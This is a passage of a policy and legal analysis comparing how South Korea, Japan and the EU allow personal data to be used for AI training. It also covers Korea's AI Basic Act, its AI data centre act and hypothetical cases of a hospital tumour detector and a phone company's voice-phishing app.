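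Notifying people before training and letting them opt out would narrow the dispute over values, because those who object on principle could keep their own data out. Developers can measure how much the refusals harm their models, and many refusals would also be good evidence that more people oppose a company's plans than it had assumed.

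## How Japan and the European Union handle the same problem

Japan also amended its law in 2026 to make more personal data available for AI development. Its parliament passed the amendment on 10 July, nearly six weeks before the vote in Seoul, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56. The European Union has no equivalent, and developers there rely on its general data protection law or, for some projects, a regulatory sandbox.

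The three systems differ most in who decides whether a project can go ahead. In Korea, the regulator decides. In Japan, the organisations that share the data decide, as long as the project fits a statutory definition. In the EU, the developer usually decides and must be able to defend the decision later.

### Japan's exception for statistics

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information does not generally require consent to collect and use personal data, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). A business has to specify its purpose and tell people about it, but it needs consent to change that purpose, acquire sensitive information or give personal data to another organisation. The last rule is a problem for developers who want to combine several organisations' data. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission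 (PPC), which has the same name as South Korea's regulator, cites growing demand for such projects in its slides *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026).

The amendment removes the consent requirement in two situations, if the data will be used only to produce statistics or something similar. A developer may acquire sensitive information that is already public, such as an illness someone mentioned in a newspaper interview. An organisation may also give personal data to another organisation, whether or not the data is public.

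In *個人情報保護法ニュース No.22* (2026), the lawyer Watanabe Masayuki breaks the new definition in Article 2(13) into five parts. The developer must start with a large amount of information, extract and analyse elements of it, and produce information about trends or characteristics. The result must not be information about an individual. The PPC's rules will also limit the exception to activities that pose little risk to people's rights.

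In the PPC's policy paper *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), compiling statistics includes AI development that can be classified as such. The idea is that a language model learns which words tend to follow others, much as a table of averages describes a population without describing anyone in it. Watanabe expects this kind of general training to qualify, but not a system that scores individual job applicants.

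The analogy fails when a model memorises its training data, because the model can then reproduce details such as a customer's phone number, which an average does not contain. An expert told a parliamentary committee that training a foundation model, the large general model behind many AI products, does not anonymise the data. The government replied that the output would be even more general than anonymised data, so the risk of identifying anyone was extremely low. The experiments on memorisation do not support this as a general claim. The upper house committee was evidently not fully convinced either, since it asked the PPC to consider the risk that models identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

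### Notice and agreements in place of approval

An organisation does not have to apply for permission to share data under the exception. It and the recipient must each publish their names and a description of the work, and sign a written agreement that the transfer falls under the exception. The recipient must keep its notice up to date and use the data only for the published work, and it generally cannot pass the data on.

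Japan's exception exists largely to permit data transfers, which help a start-up that has no data of its own. The Korean provisions probably do not allow such transfers.

According to Watanabe, the government rejected both prior review and third-party audits of models, reasoning that no general technique can prove that a model retains none of the personal data it learned from. It plans to rely on guidelines, agreements and later investigations instead. Its reasoning is a weak argument against prior review, because later investigations face the same limit, while prior review can at least keep unnecessary data out of training.

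Japan's main deterrent is a new surcharge for misusing the data, for example by selling it or using it to target advertisements. A&O Shearman reports that the surcharge applies only if the violation affects more than 1,000 people, seriously harms their interests and results from a lack of reasonable care. The government told parliament that an organisation that simply believed what the recipient said about its plans might not have taken enough care. The surcharge equals only the money or other consideration received for the violation, so a company that secretly used the data to improve its own product might owe little. Korea's fines, by contrast, depend on revenue.

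The most disputed part of the bill was its treatment of medical records. The government confirmed that organisations could share unpublished medical histories with patients' names attached, without consent. It would not require them to pseudonymise everything first, because this would burden hospitals whose records have no fixed format. But it said that sending names would be unlawful if the project clearly did not need them and they were easy to delete.

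The upper house committee voted down an amendment to exclude sensitive information. *個人情報保護法改定案が可決* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, lists five groups that opposed the bill, including the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito. The Communist member Daimon Mikishi said the bill effectively dismantled the principle of consent. Korean civic groups made much the same objection, but the Japanese critics had more to object to, because no authority in Japan will examine a project before the records are transferred.

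Korea's law will nevertheless take effect first. The main part of the Japanese amendment will take effect on a date the cabinet chooses, no later than mid-July 2028. In August 2026 the PPC produced a draft overview of the details still to be settled, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). Sakamaki (2026) reports that the PPC is also preparing a publicity campaign to build confidence in the new rules.

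### Legitimate interests in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no special exception for AI. A developer needs one of the legal bases in Article 6(1), and the most flexible is legitimate interests. It allows processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the developer or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them. PIPA's version is stricter because the controller's interests must be manifestly superior, so it can rule out processing in close cases where the GDPR would allow it.

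The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained how this applies to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It set out three steps:

1. The developer must have a lawful interest that is clearly described and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
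2. The processing must be necessary. If the developer could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none, it fails this step.
3. The developer must weigh its interest against the effects on people, including whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data.

Safeguards can affect the result of the third step. The EDPB suggested letting people opt out before training, and leaving time between collecting the data and using it so that they can opt out. The Korean Commission could impose the same requirements as conditions of approval.

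The EDPB also rejected the assumption that a trained model is automatically anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant. Japan's government answered a similar question with a general assurance, but a European developer has to answer it for each model. If a developer trained its model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer and, depending on the facts, order it to delete the data or the model.

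However, the opinion expressly did not cover reusing data for a new purpose or sensitive data such as health records, both of which are central to the Korean amendment. Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a developer that reuses data without consent or a specific law allowing it must usually show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors include the link between the purposes, the context, the type of data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, though improving a commercial product does not always count as research.

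KLRI points out that relying on legitimate interests does not give developers a clear answer about what is lawful. A Korean approval offers more certainty. But Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests. The developer must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

### The sandbox in the AI Act

Article 59 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is much closer to the Korean provisions. It lets developers in an official AI sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The project must serve a substantial public interest in one of a few areas, including health, transport safety, the environment and public services. As in Korea, the developer must also show that other data would not be enough, in this case anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data.

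The European conditions are narrower, though. The developer must need the data to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and good-quality training data. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete the data on leaving the sandbox. The authorities publish a short summary of the project.

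KLRI considers it practically impossible to develop a general-purpose model this way, because the developer would have to keep checking that all its data was lawfully collected. The Korean provisions create much the same difficulty. Korea's main advantage for developers is that an approved project does not need to run in a sandbox.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A new article would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights. They would also have to minimise the data and give people an unconditional right to object. The article would mostly confirm what the European Data Protection Board had already accepted, but the right to object would be stronger than it is now.

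The proposal would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting it and remove what they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. This exemption would help a company whose scraped web pages happen to mention illnesses, but not a hospital that deliberately trains a model on medical records. A broader definition of scientific research, which expressly allows commercial aims, could be more useful to hospitals.

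The proposal was still under negotiation in February 2026, when the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion. They supported some of the simplification but strongly opposed a separate plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Hospitals cannot rely on any of these changes unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt them.

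### A hospital group with old scans

Suppose four hospitals in one group, each a separate legal entity, want to train a model to detect tumours in the nose and sinuses. They have 60,000 head scans from patients they treated between 2015 and 2022. They can delete the patients' names, but a head scan also records the shape of the face. *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (Schwarz et al., 2019) reported that face-recognition software matched 70 of 84 volunteers' photographs to faces reconstructed from their scans. Removing the face from a scan could also remove tissue that the model needs to examine.

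| | Korea | Japan | EU, ordinary rules | EU, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The hospitals | The hospitals, within EU and national law | The sandbox authority admits the project |
| When | Before training | Before sharing, without outside review | Before training, with possible review later | Before entering the sandbox |
| Main test | Need for original data, public or social purpose, manifestly low risk | Output describes trends, not individuals | A legal basis and an exception for health data | Substantial public interest and need for personal data |
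| What a patient can do | Ask the hospital to stop | Read the notice, but usually stop the use only on limited grounds | Often object, depending on the legal basis | Use the ordinary GDPR rights |

In Korea the group has a good case for using original scans, because the identifying feature and the medical evidence are in the same part of the picture. If it had chest X-rays, it could probably replace the names with codes and use the existing rules for pseudonymised data, without applying to the Commission. The hospitals' separate legal status is a bigger problem, because an approval would not let them pool their scans. They could use federated learning instead.

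In Japan, the four hospitals could send their scans to one member of the group, or to an outside AI company, as soon as they had published their notices and signed the agreement. But the project might not qualify. Watanabe advises caution about AI that estimates a person's health risks and shows them the result, and a diagnostic model does something similar. The better view is that training only teaches the model what tumours look like, and that diagnosing a new patient is a separate use of that patient's data. The PPC will need to settle this in its rules.

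Japanese doctors also have a duty of confidentiality. The health ministry told parliament that complying with the exception would count in a doctor's favour but would not automatically make disclosure lawful. The hospitals might prefer another change in the same amendment, which makes clear that medical institutions can use the academic research exception. That exception would not cover a project whose real aim was to develop a commercial product.

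In the EU, legitimate interests would not be enough, because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception also applies. The hospitals could ask for explicit consent, which is difficult years after treatment, or rely on a law that permits research, so what they can do varies by country. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse their own treatment records for medical research, but they must pseudonymise the records and generally cannot pass them on. Public hospitals also cannot rely on legitimate interests for their public tasks.

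The hospitals would have to assess the risks to patients before they started. If a high risk remained despite their safeguards, they would have to consult the data protection authority, which has eight weeks to respond and can take six more. A European hospital may therefore wait longer for its regulator than a Korean hospital would, even though the GDPR does not normally require approval.

The sandbox may suit the group better. Article 59 lists detecting and diagnosing disease among its purposes, and the AI Act's recitals describe it as a legal basis for reusing personal data, including under the GDPR's rules on sensitive data. But the hospitals would have to delete the scans they used in the sandbox when they left it, and would need another legal basis to improve the model later.

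From 2029, European hospitals and developers should also be able to use the European Health Data Space. A public body will issue permits to use health data for research, including training algorithms, and patients will be able to opt out. Users will work in a secure environment with anonymised data, or with pseudonymised data if anonymised data is not enough. The Korean provisions do not expressly link outside approval to a right to refuse. The European system does not offer unrestricted access to original records, so our group would still have to establish whether a scan that shows a face counts as pseudonymised.

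Japan's system would get the scans to developers fastest, but patients there would depend heavily on the hospitals' judgement. The scans are sensitive enough to justify the extra weeks that Korea's review would take.

### The EU's adequacy decision for Korea

European companies can send personal data to most Korean businesses and public bodies without special contracts, because the European Commission decided on 17 December 2021 that Korea protects such data adequately. Korea's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a standard the EU's Court of Justice set in 2015, but its law does not have to be identical to the GDPR. The Commission must monitor Korean law and can suspend or repeal the decision if protection falls below that standard.

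The 2026 amendment could affect people in Europe because PIPA also covers data that arrives from there. For example, a Korean electronics company might receive recordings of French customers' calls that its Paris subsidiary collected to handle repairs. After March 2027, the Korean company could apply to train a speech model on those recordings. The callers might never find out, since the Commission's summary and the company's privacy policy could both be in Korean.

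Neither the European Commission nor the EDPB appears to have commented publicly on the amendment. In its 2021 opinion on the draft adequacy decision, the EDPB asked the Commission to look more closely at Korea's exemptions for pseudonymised data. It would probably be at least as interested in an exception for original data.

Korea can make a good case for its amendment. The GDPR also allows some reuse of personal data without consent, and Article 59 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions similar to Korea's. Korea requires its regulator to approve each project, which the GDPR's ordinary rules do not, and people keep their main rights over their data after a project is approved.

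South Korea's claim to offer protection equivalent to the EU's is weakest on notice. The GDPR generally requires a company to tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the Korean Commission regularly lifted PIPA's notice rules for companies that could easily contact their customers, the protection would be hard to call equivalent. One such approval probably would not endanger the adequacy decision, but a consistent practice could, especially if a European campaigner took it to court. The Court of Justice struck down the European Commission's arrangements for data transfers to the United States in 2015 and again in 2020.

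Japan will probably face harder questions about its mutual recognition with the EU, because its new exception lets organisations share named medical records without a regulator's approval. The two sides renewed that recognition in 2023, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). Japanese companies already have to follow supplementary rules for data received under the EU decision, as the PPC explains in *個人情報保護法における規律について* (2025), and Japan could use those rules to limit the exception for European data.

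Korea also has supplementary rules for European data. It could amend them to exclude that data from the AI special provisions or to require individual notice before training. The electronics company could meet a notice requirement fairly cheaply, because its Paris subsidiary has the customers' contact details. But it would be awkward for the Commission to guarantee French callers a notice that Korean callers do not get.

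## The AI Basic Act, the data centre act and the government's wider programme

The AI special provisions are part of a programme that the government hopes will make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Two other laws will also affect developers who use the provisions. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates AI products and services. The AI data centre special act is meant to speed up construction of the computing capacity needed for training. It takes effect on 10 March 2027, one day after the AI special provisions.

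The Ministry of Science and ICT administers both laws, while the Commission administers PIPA. *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”* (조, 2026) reports a plan to make ministries' laws more consistent. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across government, said on 6 November that ministries would write and amend their own laws around the Basic Act. That could help companies that must now read several statutes together, but the Basic Act is a poor guide to the use of personal data because it mostly concerns finished products.

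### Duties under the AI Basic Act

The Basic Act covers companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that build products or services on someone else's AI. As an example of the second group, the lawyer 이광욱 (2026) describes an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer service chatbot (*우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*). A company does not fall under the Act just because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

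The duties depend on the kind of AI, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains:

| Kind of AI | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or sound | Tell users in advance that the product uses generative AI, and label its output |
| High-impact AI, which may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas | Tell users in advance, manage risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records for five years |
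| The largest models, which take at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, use cutting-edge technology and are likely to affect basic rights widely | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk management system, and report the results to the ministry |

High-impact areas include recruitment, loan screening and medical care. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, in the English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also lists the assessment of school pupils. A company must check whether its product is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm.

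A hospital's tumour detector would probably be high-impact. Even with the Commission's approval to train it on original scans, the hospital would need a risk management plan and human supervision before doctors could use it on patients. A phone company's voice assistant for blind customers would probably count as generative AI if it composed its own replies, so the company would have to tell callers that it uses generative AI. The online shop's advertising model would probably have no special duties under the Basic Act, although the Commission should be quicker to refuse it than the other two projects.

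Companies do not have to give notice or label output if the use of AI is obvious or purely internal. Otherwise they can usually choose between a label that people can see or hear and a mark that only software can read. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video, need a label that users can clearly recognise.

### The grace period and further amendments

The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Basic Act took effect. During this period it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, about six weeks before companies can first apply under the AI special provisions, but the ministry may extend it.

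Companies are still unsure what the Basic Act requires. 조 reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by late September 2026, including 212 about notices and labels and 117 about how to tell whether a product is high-impact. One source of confusion is the ministry's guideline on invisible marks, which requires companies that use them to also tell people about the AI at least once in text or speech. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, warned that people could disagree about what counts as a "significant effect" and wanted binding legislation to clarify it.

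The Assembly amended the Basic Act before it took effect. The first changes, in force since 22 January 2026, reorganised the National AI Strategy Committee and provided support for specialists. The rest took effect on 21 July and mostly promote the use of AI. Public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and the state can help with the cost of AI for people who have difficulty using it. According to Shin & Kim, the draft decree for these changes included disabled people, older people, job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this group.

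이 reports that a further amendment, passed in October 2026, requires training data from government projects to go into AI Hub, a public collection of datasets. This could conflict with the AI special provisions. For example, if the delivery robot firm prepared its street footage with a government grant, the Commission's approval would let it train on the original faces but probably not share the footage with other developers. The firm could avoid the conflict by sharing a version with synthetic faces.

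Members of the Assembly introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes several of them:

- Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party wants the state to designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
- Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, are allowed to do.
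- Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants to treat AI that allocates work or manages employees as high-impact.
- Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party wants model developers to add marks that software can read, and the companies offering services to add labels that people can understand.

Business groups want lighter rules. 박 reports that in October the Federation of Korean Industries requested 19 changes and objected to treating AI used only inside a company the same as AI offered to customers. Internal use is already exempt from the notice and labelling rules, so this objection is strongest for the other duties. But an internal system can do serious harm, for example by rejecting job applicants.

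The government is also considering a separate law to protect users of AI services. 서 (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장*, reports on an outline that a research group presented on 30 November. The law would restrict designs that make people emotionally dependent on companion chatbots, and require AI agents to check with their users before important actions. To reduce the overlap between rules that companies fear, it would adjust duties that a company has already met under another law. But it would also add fines based on revenue, which the Basic Act lacks.

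### What the Basic Act leaves to PIPA

The Basic Act mainly protects people who use an AI product or are affected by it. It does not give a company a legal basis for training on their data. Shin & Kim gives the example of a service that uses AI to transform content its users submit. The company has to label the results under the Basic Act, but it also needs a legal basis under PIPA for any personal data in that content.

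One of the bills introduced in the summer, from Lee Hun-gi of the Democratic Party, would not change this. It would have the Basic Act state that developers may use training data that is *not* personal data. This might reassure a company that trains on machine readings or properly anonymised records, but it would not help one that needs callers' original voices.

The Basic Act may still give people some information about training, because the explanation plan for a high-impact product has to include an overview of its training data, as far as technically possible. A patient might learn from this that a tumour detector was trained on old hospital scans. But the plan is for people affected by the finished product, so it may never reach the patients whose scans the hospital used, and any information would come after training is over.

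The two laws also have very different penalties. Under the Basic Act, a company that fails to tell users about generative or high-impact AI can be fined up to 30 million won. For a phone company with revenue of 10 trillion won, the ordinary maximum under PIPA is 300 billion won, or 10,000 times as much.

Min concluded in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that PIPA was the only Korean law strong enough to regulate AI. Min was writing about a draft of the Basic Act's enforcement decree, but the low fines, the grace period and the high threshold for large models all remain. That threshold is ten times the EU AI Act's, and none of the projects discussed so far would come near it.

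PIPA can't address every risk from AI, because a system that controls factory machines could injure someone without processing any personal data. Approval to train on original data also doesn't show that a product is safe. The Commission examines how a project affects people's privacy and interests, not whether, for example, a tumour detector meets medical standards.

### The data centre act

The National Assembly combined six bills from the ruling and opposition parties into the data centre act and passed it on 7 May 2026. The government promulgated it on 9 June. The ministry published a draft enforcement decree on 20 November and is taking comments until 30 December, with a public hearing on 9 December.

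The draft specifies which centres qualify for the act's benefits, as 박 (2026), in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*, explains. A centre needs AI accelerators, which are processors suited to training and running models, and the power and cooling equipment to operate them. The racks that hold the accelerators must meet one of two thresholds:

- at least 250 kilowatts of power, making up at least half of the power for all the centre's computing equipment
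- at least 5 megawatts (MW), whatever share this represents

The centre's total power must also be no more than 1.5 times that of its computing equipment, so cooling, lighting and everything else can use at most half as much power as the computers. Centres that rent space to other companies for their AI racks can qualify too, which matters to developers that cannot build their own centres.

An operator can submit a single application for several permits, including the building permit. The ministry forwards it to the responsible agencies within seven days, and they have ten days to say whether any documents are missing. The ministry then has 30 days to review the application before it goes to the National AI Strategy Committee. The agencies start their own permit procedures only after the committee approves it.

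The data centre act has a "timeout" rule for slow agencies. If an agency does not refuse a permit within the legal period, the operator automatically receives it the next day. Shin & Kim gives the period as 150 days for assessing the effect on the power grid and 90 days for consulting on energy use. The AI special provisions have no such rule.

The grid assessment applies to new facilities that plan to use at least 10 MW. The ministry that ran it began with a pilot in August 2024, and by early December no operator had been told it had passed, according to Asia Business Daily. The draft decree exempts AI data centres outside the capital region with contracted power of up to 50 MW. The exemption covers new buildings, extensions and conversions of existing facilities.

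Local governments outside the capital region can also apply for special AI data centre zones. The ministry has 90 days to review an application, and the National AI Strategy Committee then decides. In a zone, public money can help pay for power and water supplies, roads, fast communications, energy storage and equipment to reuse waste heat. Bizhankook's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly* adds that companies in these zones can get exemptions from several charges, including those for converting farmland and forest.

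Neither Shin & Kim nor 박 mentions any rule about the data held in the centres. The act could still affect privacy indirectly by making computer processors easier to rent in Korea. A small developer would then have less reason to ask the Commission to lift the limits on processing data abroad.

### Objections about power and local effects

Critics of the data centre act, like critics of the PIPA amendment, object that it trades safeguards for speed. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, one of the four groups that opposed the original PIPA bills, also criticised the data centre bill. Its planning team leader, Lee Sun-mi, warned that the timeout rule would push officials to process applications without proper review. Participants at a forum in April were especially worried about fire safety, because data centres often contain large batteries.

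The Assembly responded by requiring the National AI Strategy Committee to approve each combined application. This is a useful check on whether a project should get special treatment, but it does not solve the fire safety problem. The committee decides before the agencies examine the permits, so it cannot know whether a fire authority that later stays silent has no objection or has run out of time. The Assembly could have excluded fire safety from the timeout rule.

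Kim Chul-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute criticised the exemption from the grid assessment. Kim argued that Korea has enough electricity overall and that its main problem, a lack of transmission capacity in the capital region, does not justify excessive privileges elsewhere. If an operator uses the public grid cheaply and then fails, the public may have to bear the cost.

The 50 MW limit partly addresses this objection because larger centres will still need an assessment. The ministry plans to prioritise very large projects and to drop the non-technical part of the assessment in special zones. But ten centres of 50 MW each could use as much power as one of 500 MW, and 박 mentions no limit on their combined demand. The ministry should at least count neighbouring centres together, so that an operator can't avoid the assessment by splitting a large project into smaller ones.

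The draft also requires an operator to register a construction date no more than a year away. This should discourage companies from reserving the exemption for projects they may never build, but it does not protect the public if an operator builds a centre and then goes bankrupt.

Residents have a weaker position, because Article 16 makes collecting their opinions optional. The ministry has promised to issue consultation guidelines in the first half of 2027, possibly after the act takes effect on 10 March. Applications for special zones must include a plan for winning residents' acceptance, but centres outside the zones can also get permits. People living near those centres may therefore have as little say as callers whose voices are used to train AI models.

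Environmental groups wanted the act to require renewable energy and public reports on energy use. Bizhankook contrasts the act with German law, which requires large data centres to get half their electricity from renewable sources, rising to all of it by 2027. The Korean act lets operators buy renewable electricity directly from producers but does not require them to. The Assembly removed a plan to allow similar direct purchases from gas power plants, because of concerns about the national grid.

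Operators are not fully satisfied with the power rules either. According to 정 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 전력망 정비·산업용 전기요금 개선 필요*, Eo Gi-gu of the Democratic Party asked the government to change the basic electricity charge, because data centres start up in stages, and to quickly settle the technical rules for connecting to the grid. A shorter permit procedure will not help operators much if they then have to wait years for a power line.

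### The Commission's plan for 2027 to 2029

The Commission's own AI programme goes well beyond the new approvals. On 3 July 2026 it presented the Third Basic Plan for personal data protection, which covers 2027 to 2029. The plan contains 12 tasks (방, 2026, *개보위 "AI 유연 적용 규율로 전환"...'3차 개인정보 기본계획' 발표*). It mainly aims to replace uniform rules from before the spread of AI with general principles and risk-based protections.

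Some of the plan would help developers work with less original data. The Commission wants more regional centres where organisations can combine and use pseudonymised or anonymised data, and more research into technologies that protect privacy. If this research produces better synthetic voices or faces, fewer companies will be able to show that they need original data, so fewer projects will qualify under the AI special provisions.

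The plan also covers problems that an approval for training does not solve. The Commission wants to decide who is responsible when an AI agent processes personal data on its own, and how people can exercise their rights when robots and other machines constantly record them. For example, a pedestrian may object to a delivery robot filming her even if the operator never trains a model on the footage.

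For companies that are unsure about the law, the Commission plans an "AX" support scheme, where AX stands for AI transformation. The scheme would bring together several existing services, as 방 reports:

- The Commission can explain how it interprets a particular rule.
- In a prior adequacy review, it examines a planned service and works out with the company how to comply.
- In a no-action letter, it tells a company that it does not intend to take action over a described practice.

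These services suit companies that may already have a legal basis. A robot firm could ask whether using its footage to correct a steering fault is "reasonably related" to the reason it collected the footage. If it is, the firm does not need approval under the AI special provisions. If not, a favourable interpretation should not replace the three conditions and the public decision that the Assembly required.

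The Commission would then advise developers, approve their projects, supervise them and fine them. A company that followed official advice could reasonably object to a later fine. The Commission should publish a summary of each answer that permits training on original data, so that the support scheme does not become a private way to bypass the approval procedure.

In its July report to the president, the Commission also included an on-site inspection in the procedure for the AI special provisions, before the expert committee and the Commission consider the application. Reviewers could then check for themselves who can open an archive instead of relying on the applicant's description, but the inspection would make it harder to finish a review within 30 days.

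The Commission also wants to improve compensation for data leaks. In October 2026 its chair, Song Kyung-hee, told the Assembly that it would strengthen the damages rules by making companies prove their case more fully, according to 방. Song also asked lawmakers to pass a bill creating a fund that would use money from fines to help victims. This would answer one of the objections that Open Net Korea and other groups raised after the SK Telecom breach.

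### Fewer requests for consent

The Commission plans to announce a wider reform of personal data rules in December 2026 and then seek a bill to put it into effect. It does not appear to have published the plan by 5 December. At a public debate at Yonsei University on 1 November, about 90% of participants said that the rules needed to change for the AI era, according to 방. This figure doesn't show which changes they wanted.

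The reform is mainly meant to stop companies from repeatedly asking for consent for the same service. A shop that needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel could rely on their contract instead of asking for separate consent at each step. Companies would still need separate consent for health and biometric data. An official told 최 that the Commission did not intend to abolish consent for all processing, and that the law itself would set the new criteria.

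If the bill defines a service broadly, the plan could make the AI special provisions less important. For example, if "providing phone service" included training a general speech model, a phone company could use its customers' calls for that training without meeting the three conditions or applying to the Commission. In the airport case, much already depended on whether the authorities treated training as part of the original purpose.

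The bill should therefore state that ending the requirement for repeated consent does not by itself permit training for a new product. It could also require clear notice and an easy way to refuse, which would give customers something useful in place of the consent forms they no longer see.

### A voice-phishing detector under the three laws

Suppose the phone company wants to offer an app that warns customers when a caller seems to be attempting voice phishing. It has recordings of fraudulent calls that customers sent in so that it could block the numbers, and recordings of ordinary calls to its help line. It wants to use both sets to train a model to distinguish fraudulent calls from ordinary ones.

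| Stage | Main law | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on old calls | PIPA's AI special provisions | The Commission's approval |
| Renting computers | Data centre act | No permit of its own |
| Launching the app | AI Basic Act | A check for high-impact AI, and notice to users if required |
| Checking live calls | PIPA's ordinary rules or a sandbox exemption | A legal basis for processing both speakers' data |

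The company collected neither set of recordings to build a detector, so it would probably need approval to use the original calls. It can easily show a social benefit, because the app could prevent people from losing their savings. The need for original voices is less obvious. Many fraudsters use scripts, and a model might recognise the scripts from transcripts with invented names and account numbers. The company should test such a model first, then show how many more frauds it detects when the voices are included.

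If the app also tries to recognise known criminals by their voices, the company will have to process biometric data. This is sensitive information, so the Commission would have to lift the restriction in Article 23 and would probably require a risk factor assessment. The recordings also contain the victims' voices, which the company does not need for this, so it could remove the victims' side of the conversation from that part of the training.

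A model small enough to run on a phone does not need a new data centre. The phone company could rent a few racks in a 40 MW centre outside the capital region. Under the draft decree, the centre's operator would not need a grid assessment, but the phone company would still have to protect the recordings as its approval requires. Centres built under the new act may open too late for the first approved projects, so the company would probably start in an existing one.

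Before launching the app, the company has to check whether the app is high-impact under the Basic Act. The Act lists the use of biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests, so an app that only warns its user is probably outside that category. If the company sent matching voices to the police, the app would be much more likely to count as high-impact. The company should repeat the check if a bank wants to use the app's results to refuse loans.

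An app that only displays a fraud score is not generative AI. If it writes a summary of the call or composes a spoken warning, it probably is, and the company has to tell users so unless it is already obvious. A sentence on the app's first screen would be enough notice, but the company would also have to consider how to label the generated summary or warning.

The three laws largely leave open how a finished phishing-detection app can lawfully analyse new calls. The Commission's approval covers training, not this later use, and the other person on the call has not installed the app. The phishing detector that entered the regulatory sandbox in July 2026 has a temporary exemption, but other companies would need their own exemption or another legal basis. Processing calls on the user's phone and deleting the audio immediately would reduce the risk, but these steps alone would not make the processing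 lawful.

The app will also make mistakes. A son who calls his mother from a new number to ask for money may sound like a fraudster. If the app only shows a warning, his mother can ignore it. If it ends the call automatically, the son may have a right under PIPA to ask for an explanation or a review, provided that ending the call counts as a fully automated decision about him. The Basic Act's notice would not help him, because the company gives it to the app's user.
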